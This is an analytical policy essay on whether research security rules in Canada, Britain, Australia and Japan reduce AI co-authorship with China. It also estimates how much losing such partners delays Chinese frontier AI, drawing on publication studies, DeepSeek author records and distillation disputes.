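Much of the literature in these counts has little influence. Frontier AI is better represented at the conferences where researchers present the most important published work in machine learning. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed the authors' institutions for all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, accepted in 2025 from 21,575 submissions. Tsinghua University came first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences,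 according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. China also overtook the United States in the number of papers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

No university in Canada, Britain, Australia or Japan has nearly that much weight. At AAAI, another leading conference, Chinese institutions supplied the first author of 680 of the 1,589 papers in 2020. Institutions in the four countries together supplied 172.

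NISTEP also mapped joint papers at four leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI. The link between the United States and China was the strongest of any pair of countries and had been growing, as had China's links with other countries. So the decline in China's foreign share does not mean its best AI researchers have turned inwards. But the United States was China's main partner at these conferences, as it was in the journals.

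Some of these links depend on Chinese scientists abroad. In *Analysis of international conference trends*, Kamada looked at AAAI 2020 papers whose first authors had names that appeared to be Chinese. Many of these first authors worked at universities in America, Europe or Australia and wrote with Chinese companies and universities. Names are a crude guide, since a visiting student and a third-generation Australian may both have Chinese names. Still, if this pattern is common, a good part of the foreign help to Chinese AI comes from people who trained in China and kept in touch with colleagues there.

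Nearly a third of China's highly cited papers in 2024 had a foreign co-author, against a fifth of all its papers, according to China Daily. This is the best evidence in these counts that China gets something valuable from its partners. But the figures cover every field, not just AI, and citations are a poor measure of who helped whom. A joint paper may be cited by the authors' colleagues in both countries, and strong Chinese groups find foreign partners more easily than weak ones. Chinese scientists were also the first authors on about 75% of the joint papers, which usually means that they did most of the work.

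The British report has a similar finding for Britain. Joint AI papers with China had a field-weighted citation impact of 2.1, meaning they were cited 2.1 times as often as the world average for their field and year, while papers by British authors alone scored 1.64. Both sides can point to better-cited papers as a reason to continue, but neither can prove that the partnership caused the difference.

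Other evidence suggests that China's AI research is less connected than its size would imply. Ling reports in *China churning out AI research* that the Nature Index found China relatively "decoupled" in 2019–23 from global networks led by the United States. Britain ranked fourth in output but had stronger international ties.

### Are the partners military universities or Tsinghua?

There does not seem to be a published count of how many AI papers from the four countries involve institutions on a list like Canada's, and the available rankings give only a rough idea.

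*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranked universities by the number of papers they wrote with companies at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023. Zhejiang University led with 321, ahead of Tsinghua with 303 and Peking with 265. The University of Science and Technology of China had 234 and Shanghai Jiao Tong 179. Canada's research security rules list none of these five universities. They do list Beihang, which had 124 papers, slightly more than Carnegie Mellon in the United States.

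So the listed universities matter to Chinese AI but are not central to it. The ranking probably understates their role, because it stops at ten institutions and the Harbin Institute of Technology and other listed universities may rank just below. It also counts partnerships with companies, and foreign professors may choose different partners than companies do. A control engineer in Manchester is more likely than a specialist in language models to have a partner in Harbin, so the listed share could be much higher in the specialities where Britain works most with China.

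Canada's list would affect roughly 1% of China's computing and mathematics papers. Canadians co-wrote about 3% of those papers in 2019–21, and the estimate assumes that a third of the co-written papers involved a listed institution, which is probably too high for AI. Of the affected papers, the STRAC policy would restrict only those that came from a covered federal grant.

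## Have the rules reduced joint research with China?

Nobody has shown that the rules in Canada, Britain, Australia or Japan reduced the number of papers their researchers write with Chinese colleagues. Public funding for joint projects has fallen steeply in Australia and Britain, but the number of papers British researchers wrote with Chinese colleagues kept rising. The strongest evidence that political pressure can cut joint research comes from the United States, where the pressure began earlier and included criminal prosecutions.

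*The Securitization of Science*, a May 2026 conference draft by Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University, is the most ambitious attempt to find effects of research security policy in publication data. Wagner concludes that governments made collaboration more difficult but did not drive researchers out of sensitive fields. Her figures are useful but too weak to support that conclusion.

### Why did nursing fall further than computer science?

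Wagner took China's publication counts from Elsevier's Scopus database and grouped the subject fields into tiers by military relevance. She put computer science, engineering, materials science, chemical engineering and physics in the top tier because American export controls and security policy cover them and their results can be used fairly directly in weapons or intelligence work. She put medicine, nursing, dentistry, the social sciences and the humanities in the bottom tier.

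Wagner found that after 2018, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and similar fields, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry, the health professions and neuroscience. If the rules had scared researchers away from risky partnerships, the top-tier fields in the first group should have had the larger drop.

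Wagner's explanation starts from the "invisible college", sociologists' term for the informal networks in which scientists pick partners for their skill and reputation. She argues that disclosure forms and risk reviews make every foreign partnership a bit more trouble, so researchers drop the ones they value least, such as those that survive out of habit, and keep the rest. Wagner thinks the most valuable partnerships are in fast-moving fields like computer science, where Chinese groups are strong. She calls the result "adaptive participation", in which researchers keep collaborating but may switch partners or describe their work in less sensitive terms.

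To show that foreign partners still matter, she uses field-weighted citation impact, on which the world average is 1.0. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors scored between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022. The score for papers by Chinese teams alone rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 by 2024–25. The latest scores are provisional, because papers take years to collect citations. Chinese researchers also cite each other heavily. Only about a third of citations to Chinese papers between 1980 and 2022 came from abroad, against about half for America and the European Union, according to The Economist's *Too much Chinese science is ignored by the West*.

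### Policy or China's own growth?

Wagner's totals show how much of the falling share is arithmetic. Subtracting the purely Chinese papers from all Chinese papers gives the number of joint ones:

| Chinese papers in Scopus | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 | 117% |
| Chinese authors only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 | 133% |
| With a foreign co-author | 140,000 | 230,000 | 64% |
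| Foreign share | 23% | 18% | |

The draft gives the growth in total output as 54%, apparently because Wagner divided the increase by the 2025 total instead of the 2018 total. She also says joint work grew very slowly, but it grew 64% over seven years, or about 7% a year.

She is right that a falling share does not mean anyone withdrew. But policy can also show up in the data as domestic growth. When a professor in Wuhan loses a Canadian partner and writes the paper with a colleague in Nanjing instead, a joint paper becomes a domestic one. To remain 23% of Chinese output, joint papers would have had to reach about 304,000 in 2025, or 74,000 more than they did. Scopus totals cannot show how many of those 74,000 are missing because of policy and how many because Chinese researchers no longer needed a foreign partner.

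Comparing sensitive fields with harmless ones probably doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups would have followed different trends even without the policies. Wagner herself says that Chinese policy encouraged domestic research in the health fields, which makes nursing a poor comparison for computer science. Measuring declines in percentage points is also misleading when fields start from different levels. A drop from 20% to 15% and a drop from 60% to 45% both remove a quarter of the foreign share, but one is 5 points and the other is 15.

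The draft also mixes periods. Wagner's abstract covers 2018 to 2025, while her methods section describes annual field data for 2018 to 2022. Another passage shows the foreign share of computer science and engineering rising instead of falling, because it covers 2008 to 2022. The field data stop in 2022, so they cannot show any effect of Canada's STRAC policy or Australia's visa test, which both began in 2024.

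Her figures also combine all foreign partners. ASPI found that Chinese researchers strengthened their ties with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran as their work with Americans shrank. If a computer scientist in Xi'an replaces a partner in Texas with one in Riyadh, the foreign share stays the same, even though the American policy has worked.

Wagner acknowledges most of this. Her analysis has no policy variable or control group, and she writes that the data cannot link any change to any particular rule.

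ASPI tried to correct for growth by dividing the joint papers of two countries by the geometric mean of their outputs:

intensity = joint papers ÷ √(output of A × output of B)

This only partly solves the problem. If China's output doubles and nothing else changes, the intensity falls by 29% even though nobody has stopped collaborating. ASPI found that US-Chinese intensity had fallen since 2019 and that British-Chinese intensity had been flat since 2021, and concluded that research security policies were having an effect. This is fairly convincing for the United States, because the unadjusted volume of joint work also fell. The flat British intensity could be a result of China's growth.

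Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–21, followed by a period of "strategic bifurcation". They attribute some of the change to political intervention, but dividing the years into phases cannot separate its effect from that of the pandemic, which began during the peak.

### "Facial recognition" and "face recognition"

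Wagner also looked for adaptation in the words researchers use. She compared the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2014–17 with those from 2019–23, using about 9,000 papers with at least one Chinese address and 14,400 from the whole world. These are some of the changes in how often a word appeared:

| Word | All computer science papers | Papers with a Chinese address |
|---|---|---|
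| Facial recognition | −53% | −100% |
| Face recognition | −32% | −31% |
| Cryptography | −6% | −63% |
| Surveillance | +17% | −45% |
| Jamming | +382% | −51% |
| Drone | +147% | +629% |
| Agriculture | +289% | +1,580% |
| Healthcare | +291% | +57% |

She thinks this is because researchers avoided words that attract suspicion and described their work in civilian terms. The falls in "surveillance" and "jamming" do need explaining, but her full list of security-related words became 122% more common in the Chinese papers, compared with 86% worldwide. Authors also wrote about drones seven times as often, which makes it hard to believe they were hiding the military relevance of their work.

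Comparing "facial recognition" with "face recognition" is a useful check because the terms mean the same thing. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample, while "face recognition" fell exactly as it did everywhere else. The most likely reason is that "facial recognition" was already rare in the sample, so a few papers could change the result.

The sample also includes every paper with a Chinese address, and most of those have no foreign co-author. Chinese teams writing alone have little reason to soften their abstracts for foreign funders. Wagner calls the text analysis preliminary, and it would be much more informative if she ran it only on joint papers.

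### What the American crackdown did

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to early 2022. Its stated aim was to stop Chinese economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or income while receiving federal grants. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the programme's effect on researchers in China.

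Aghion and colleagues compared two groups of researchers based in China. The first group was 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. The second was 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. Aghion and colleagues tracked both groups from 2013 to 2021 and measured how far the first group's results moved away from the second's after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, deals with the growth problem much better than Wagner's because China's rising budgets helped both groups.

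The researchers with American partners lost about 7% of their joint output with Americans, and about 14% of that in top journals. They mostly lost new and recent partners, while long-standing partnerships stayed as common or became slightly more so. They found as many new partners elsewhere, but these had weaker citation records. Their total number of papers fell by only about 1%, but their citations fell by 6% and their papers in top journals by about 9%. Among the most-cited third, citations fell by about 13%.

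The national figures show a similar pattern. Aghion and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors and found that the American share of Chinese papers fell from 3.5% in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021. The European share was 2.4% in both years. Growth in Chinese output should have reduced both shares.

The group that Aghion and colleagues studied lost papers equal to about 1% of China's top-journal output. Their rough estimate for all Chinese researchers suggests that China published about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 when it would otherwise have published 72,000. That probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that every researcher who lost an American partner suffered in the same proportion as those who depended most on such partners.

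There are other reasons for caution:

- The two groups followed similar paths before 2018 only after the economists adjusted for field, seniority and earlier output.
- Their "China Initiative" also includes health research investigations that began a few months earlier, and the data end during the pandemic.
- A similar study by other researchers found a considerably smaller effect.
- The 2023 version of the paper, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*, reported a shift towards basic research that the 2025 version no longer finds.

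The break may also have started before the prosecutions. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that collaboration between American and Chinese researchers, adjusted for the size of the two research systems, had been falling since 2015. But Aghion and colleagues found no sign of a downward trend before 2018 in the group they studied, and I give their result more weight than any other on this question.

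### Scientists who changed the subject

The other American study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues in 2009–13 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all from other countries. After 2018 the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the matched group. Their funding from all sources fell by about 11%, though that estimate is less certain.

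They also moved away from their usual topics. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those the scientist had cited in earlier years. The shift began in 2019. Some scientists changed topic before they won any new grant, so new funding does not fully explain the shift.

This supports part of Wagner's argument, since researchers under pressure do adapt, and they change more than the words in an abstract. Changing topic was associated with smaller funding losses in low-risk fields but larger ones in high-risk fields, such as electronics and nanotechnology. Li and colleagues defined a high-risk field by how many of its scientists had stopped publishing, which makes the finding a little circular. They also did not measure whether the scientists kept their Chinese co-authors, so a scientist who moved from chips to fluid dynamics may or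 may not have kept the same partner in Beijing.

### How far do the American results carry?

A Canadian professor in 2022 mainly had to fear a rejected funding application, whereas an American professor in 2019 could fear arrest. Canadian funders refused only 36 applications on security grounds in almost three years. I would therefore expect researchers in the four countries to be less wary in general of working with China than those in the United States. That may be changing in Britain, because MI5's September 2026 alert put researchers with ties to one Chinese funder at risk of prosecution.

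Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses in fields that Americans dominate, where Chinese researchers have few equally good alternative partners. Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan dominate few fields, so their researchers should be easier to replace.

Canada's STRAC policy is stricter than the China Initiative in one respect, though. It bars about 100 named institutions from covered grants, while the China Initiative did not ban any partnership. STRAC could reduce joint work with Beihang University by more than the American average and have almost no effect on joint work with Tsinghua University.

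Even a large effect would barely show up in data like Wagner's. If Canadians' 3% share of China's computing and mathematics papers fell by almost a third, as the American share did, the foreign share of those papers would drop by one percentage point.

### Less money, more papers

Support for joint work has dropped most clearly in Australia. ASPI reports that Australian Research Council funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. The University of Technology Sydney's *Australian government support for research collaboration* (2023) examined three of the council's grant schemes from 2019 to 2023 and found that support for projects with China had fallen sharply compared with support for projects with other countries. In the largest scheme, the number of projects with Chinese partners dropped from between 50 and 80 a year to 23 in the 2022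 round.

The comparison with other countries makes it unlikely that a general squeeze on grants caused the fall. Researchers of mainland Chinese background who work in Australia also kept their place on winning teams, which suggests that the change affected partners in China in particular. Cooney-O'Donoghue (2024) describes the decline as part of growing government control over universities, including the foreign interference guidelines. It is still unclear whether officials turned projects down or applicants left Chinese partners out to be safe, and how many of the partnerships carried on without the grant.

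UK Research and Innovation's funding for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to ASPI. But joint papers with China rose from 7.1% of British output in 2018 to 10.9% in 2022, and from 16.5% to 23.5% in engineering, according to Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2024*. The share of British AI papers with Chinese co-authors also rose over these years.

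The rules could still have held back an even larger rise. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) reported in September that British academics had criticised the tighter rules. But Brexit encouraged ties with China. The magazine's *Brexit led UK scholars to seek funding from China, study finds* (2025) described a study of almost 90,000 papers, which found that British scholars had turned more to China for funding as their relations with Europe became uncertain. A simple before-and-after count would attribute both effects to the security rules.

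*The west grows wary of Chinese research*, published by The Peak in August 2023, reported that Canada's joint research output with China was 13% below its 2020 high. China's growth cannot explain a fall in the number of papers, but the pandemic might. Canada's STRAC policy did not yet exist when the article appeared.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the Canadian, British or Australian rules on joint papers. Japan's rules would be even harder to study, because the main one applies to transfers of technology inside laboratories, which papers do not record. The closest Canadian item is *Canada's Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC) Policy*, a talk in McMaster University's repository about using publication data to measure the policy's effect on institutions. The repository does not include any results.

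Canada is the best place to try, because its published list divides Chinese universities into two groups. A study could count Canadian papers in sensitive fields with listed universities, such as Harbin Institute of Technology, and with unlisted ones, such as Zhejiang University, before and after the policy. It could then do the same for Britain, which has no such list:

effect = (change with listed − change with unlisted in Canada) − (the same difference in Britain)

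Suppose Canada's joint papers with listed universities fell by 25% while those with unlisted universities grew by 5%, a gap of −30 points. Suppose also that Britain's joint papers with the same two groups grew by 5% and 15%, a gap of −10 points. The estimated effect of the Canadian list would be the difference between these gaps, −20 points. The comparison would remove the effect of China's overall growth, which raises the numbers for both groups in both countries.

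This would miss a chilling effect that spread to all Chinese partners, because if Canadians also became nervous about unlisted universities such as Zhejiang, the gap between the groups would shrink and the policy would look weaker than it was. Comparing Canadian and British work with unlisted universities could detect this. The study would also have to separate papers that acknowledge a federal grant from those that do not, since researchers may keep working with a Harbin colleague on unfunded projects, as the policy allows.

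Such studies are feasible. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) compared countries that have visa-free entry to China with countries that don't, and found that joint papers with China increased for those with visa-free entry. The increase was clear only in countries with weaker research systems, so small effects in countries like Canada and Britain may be hard to detect.

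Timing also makes the effect hard to measure. STRAC exempts grants that were already running, so its effects will appear slowly. A team that applied in autumn 2024 might have received its money in 2025 and published its first papers in 2026, with most still to come. But ministers announced the idea in February 2023, and by that June some Canadian scientists had already stopped applying for grants or quietly cut ties with Chinese colleagues, according to Science|Business' *The security crackdown by Canadian government is hampering research collaboration with China* (2023). A before-and-after comparison therefore has to end its "before" period in 2022 and can hardly start its "after" period until 2027.

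## Does losing these partners slow Chinese frontier AI?

Losing university partners in Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan probably delays Chinese frontier AI by a few days a year, and may not delay it at all. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured how losing such a partner affects a frontier model. Researchers have instead traced where one leading developer's staff trained, which universities Chinese companies write papers with, and what happened to science when scientists lost their foreign contacts a century ago.

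### What a frontier developer gets from each link

DeepSeek's own staff write its main technical papers. The December 2024 report on its V3 model credits 197 people, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data and 17 handled business and compliance, according to Zegart and Johnston's 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. None of these roles resembles what a foreign professor usually does as a co-author.

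Chinese companies that write papers with universities do so mostly with Chinese ones. Eight of the ten universities with the most company co-authored papers are Chinese, and none is in Canada, Britain, Australia or Japan. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, by Yamauchi and Katsurai, puts the Chinese total at nine because it includes Nanyang Technological University, which is in Singapore. Alibaba, which had 544 such papers, often worked with Zhejiang University in its home city of Hangzhou. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, also found Chinese universities working actively with Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

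A foreign co-author's idea can still reach a company indirectly, for instance from a professor in Melbourne through a group at Zhejiang University to Alibaba. This is most likely to matter in research on making models cheaper to train and run. Such research needs little computing power, and Chinese developers badly want it because they are short of chips. But Chinese universities are also strong in this field. Tsinghua's specialities include knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one.

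Funding is the least useful part of these partnerships for a frontier developer. A Chinese company that pays for a laboratory in Sydney can buy much the same thing in Hangzhou. Public grants for joint projects are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model. DeepSeek put the final training run for V3 at about $6 million, and outside experts cited by Zegart and Johnston think the company's true computing costs were closer to half a billion dollars. UK Research and Innovation's funding for joint projects with China in 2022 was £400,000 across all fields of research, about a thousandth of the higher figure.

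Visiting positions offer more because visitors can pick up tacit knowledge, though seldom about very large training runs, which few universities carry out. A doctoral student in Edinburgh learns to choose a problem, design an experiment and recognise a bad result. These skills are valuable in any AI company, but Tsinghua and Peking University also teach them.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

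Zegart and Johnston looked up the authors of DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex and listed every institution on record for each person. They found a usable history for 201 people:

- 111 had only ever had ties to Chinese institutions.
- 49 had been at an American institution at some point, and 31 of those had stayed for just one year.
- 171 were at Chinese institutions in 2025, and 15 at American ones.

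The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has many institutes, had ties to 53 of the researchers. Peking University had ties to 21 and Tsinghua to 16, and neither university is on Canada's list.

Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, adding DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2% a year earlier.

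DeepSeek's core researchers had more experience abroad than the rest. Of the 31 who worked on all seven papers, only ten are recorded as having stayed in China throughout their careers. The 80 authors with American ties were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. This is some evidence that foreign training helps, although American universities also choose students who are already strong.

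Zegart and Johnston's 2025 study lists four members of this core team with ties to Canada, Britain, Australia or Japan. Daya Guo was at Microsoft Research in Britain, and Jiashi Li was at Hoshi University in Japan. Dejian Yang was at Pharmaron in Britain and then at the University of Technology Sydney, and Liyue Zhang had a tie to an institution in Canada. Guo and Yang were also "core contributors" to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

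These records look unreliable. Hoshi University teaches pharmacy and Pharmaron does contract research for drug companies, so language-model engineers are unlikely to have worked at either. OpenAlex also connects DeepSeek authors to Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, so it has probably merged some of them with doctors and chemists who share their names. It also misses people such as a master's student who spent a year in Manchester and published nothing. Even if Guo's entry is right, Britain's ATAS clearance usually does not apply to private AI companies such as Microsoft.

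Foreign training has mattered elsewhere in Chinese AI. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, according to KrASIA. But both gained their experience in the United States, where British and Australian rules do not apply.

### Better-cited papers

One argument that cutting links slows China down rests on citations. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) compared AI papers led from China with and without an American co-author, matching them on year, team size and the last author's institution. From 2000 to 2021, the joint papers consistently collected more citations in their first two years.

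AlShebli and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared papers by the same last author and when they ignored citations from the authors' own country. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other branches of computer science. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at the five leading AI conferences, where reviewers cannot see the authors' names.

The most relevant result for the four countries comes from a side analysis that AlShebli and colleagues call exploratory. It found that China's AI papers with Australian, British and Canadian partners had more impact than its papers with Americans. If that is right, losing a partner in London may hurt a Chinese group more than losing one in Boston.

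The foreign partners may not have caused the extra citations, because strong projects attract partners more easily and matching on team size does not correct for this. The data also end in 2021, before large language models came to dominate the field.

CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* found something similar across all fields for 2010 to 2019. China's count of highly cited papers drops significantly without those that have a foreign co-author. Removing those papers exaggerates the loss, however, because it leaves out whatever the Chinese authors would have written instead. Aghion and colleagues' study of the China Initiative found that Chinese researchers who lost American partners published almost as many papers as before, though less often in top journals.

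### What happened to science after 1914

The strongest evidence that scientists need foreign contact comes from the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened when the war split science into an Allied and a German-led camp. Allied scientists then kept German scientists out of most international conferences and associations, and the boycott officially ended only in 1926.

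Iaria and colleagues first measured how much contact was lost. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, and by 1917 it took about 500. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Scientists kept citing the other side's pre-war papers as before, so the drop probably happened because they did not know about the new work, not out of spite.

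Before 1914, American biochemists relied heavily on the best foreign research, much of it German, while American biologists relied on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the best foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The most productive scientists lost the most. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%.

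The damage Iaria and colleagues describe came from scientists being unable to read each other's new work. The same loss of access would have an enormous effect on Chinese AI, but none of the research security rules in the four countries stops anyone in China from reading a paper. A professor in Vancouver who drops a Chinese co-author still posts the results online, and the former co-author can download them the same day. Iaria and colleagues note that research is physically much easier to get hold of now than it was then, and that the main difficulty is picking out the important papers among millions.

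Trained models circulate as well. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Chinese companies have gained from this openness too. In 2023 the start-up 01.AI reached the top of a ranking of open models with a system that used some of the technology in Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*.

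American companies' secret training methods are the nearest modern equivalent of the delayed German journals. This secrecy does hold Chinese developers back, but professors in the four countries mostly do not know those methods either.

### Chips, and the outputs of American models

Working with foreign co-authors cannot make up for a Chinese developer's shortage of computing power. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, by the research group Epoch AI, looked at hiring by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies, which still relied on Nvidia's chips while exploring Chinese ones. In November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to chips like Nvidia's.

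A shortage of chips may make ideas more valuable to a company. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model cost 42.5% less to train than its older and weaker 67B model, thanks partly to a more efficient design. Losing a foreign professor who could supply an improvement like that would matter, but DeepSeek's own staff produced this one, and the company published it.

Chinese developers can also learn from the frontier more directly by training on the outputs of American models. In this commercial use of distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, built 10,750 training examples in two languages from them and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than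 300 Chinese documents, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

American security agencies think distillation is central to Chinese progress. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, through proxies, cloud providers and shared subscriptions. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost.

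China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use and said American developers had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to the Associated Press report *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), published in Broadband Breakfast.

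Both governments have obvious motives, and it is unclear how much distillation helps. Reuters noted that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work. Even so, distillation gives a developer millions of worked examples from the world's best models, which no computer science department in the four countries can offer, and visa refusals do not prevent it.

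### How far behind is the best Chinese model?

By mid-2026 the best models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about two to three and a half months, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

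Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index.
- In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.
- A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimated four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for.

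The private tests are probably a better guide to the models' general abilities. They may also be the tests where distilled models look worst.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed a great deal from almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Canada's STRAC policy and Australia's visa test both took effect in spring 2024, so Chinese developers narrowed the gap while the rules were in force. They might have done so slightly faster without them. The gap also depends on how quickly American companies release their models, so it can shrink even if Chinese progress slows.

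### An upper bound of about 11 days a year

A rough calculation shows how large the delay could be. It is an illustration, and its assumptions deliberately exaggerate the effect. Suppose the four countries supplied 3% of the research input to Chinese frontier AI, that China lost all of it and never replaced any, and that progress is proportional to input. Progress would then run at 97% of its former speed, and a year's progress would take 365 ÷ 0.97, or about 376 days. In general:

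extra days = 365 × share lost ÷ (1 − share lost)

The 3% is a guess based on co-authorship data. Researchers in the four countries co-wrote at most 11.7% of China's computing and mathematics papers in 2019–21. If they did a quarter of the work on each, they did about 3% of the total work. A quarter is reasonable because Chinese scientists are first authors on about three-quarters of China's joint papers.

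Other assumptions give other answers:

| What the four countries supply | Share of input | Delay to a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Only the papers that Canada's list could affect | 1% | 4 days |
| A quarter of the work on every joint paper | 3% | 11 days |
| The share of DeepSeek authors whom OpenAlex placed in Australia, Canada, Britain or Singapore in 2025 | 5% | 19 days |
| A quarter of the work, counted double because joint papers get about twice the citations | 6% | 23 days |
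| All of the work on every joint paper | 11.7% | 48 days |
| The whole contribution of the four core DeepSeek researchers with a recorded stop there, out of 28 | 14% | 61 days |

The 5% comes from about 10 of DeepSeek's 201 authors, and many of those 10 are probably different people with the same names. The last row uses an absurd assumption, that DeepSeek would have had nobody in those four researchers' places, to show that even then the delay would be only two months.

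A permanent 3% loss of research would make five years of progress take about 56 days longer. But the assumption of no replacement is the least realistic of the three, because Chinese researchers who lose one partner usually find another or do the work at home. The assumption that progress slows in proportion to lost research is also doubtful. If chips are the main limit, 3% less research might slow progress by only 1% or so. If each 1% loss of research slowed progress by half a percent, the 11-day delay would shrink to less than six days.

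The calculation could be too low if a single foreign partner had an idea that nobody else would have had for years, because an average over thousands of papers would not show this. But losing that partner would cause a delay only if the idea also stayed out of published papers, and academics seldom keep their best ideas to themselves.

### Could the rules help Chinese AI?

Exclusion could push China to rely more on itself, as Chinese officials like to argue. Chip controls are the usual example, since Chinese companies have turned to domestic chips partly because they cannot buy enough American ones. There is much less reason to expect this effect from research security rules, because China was already building up its universities and writing most of its AI papers without foreign co-authors. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) put the share with only Chinese authors at more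 than 70%.

Rules that drive experienced scientists home are a more serious worry. Returning scientists raise the quality of the work around them, according to SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford centre's summary of a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou. Measured by citations, the work of local scientists who co-authored with a returnee was about 8% higher in quality that year and about 15% higher three years later. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a gain of roughly 17% among local scientists who had never worked with any returnee. The 17% figure is suspiciously large for one person, and good institutions probably attract returnees because they are already improving.

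Researchers who return to China also bring their foreign contacts. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54% of their later papers with American co-authors, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not. A policy that sends researchers back to China may therefore lead to new collaborations as well as ending existing ones.

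It is less clear whether the rules send people home. Li and colleagues found that 8% of the American scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, against 5% of the comparison group. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing, and fell disproportionately on scientists of Asian descent. But these figures don't measure moves to China, since scientists who stopped publishing may have retired or joined companies, and those who moved to Tsinghua would probably have kept publishing. No comparable figures exist for the four countries. Departures could matter a great deal in the United States, where researchers born and educated in China have long played major roles in the leading AI laboratories, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

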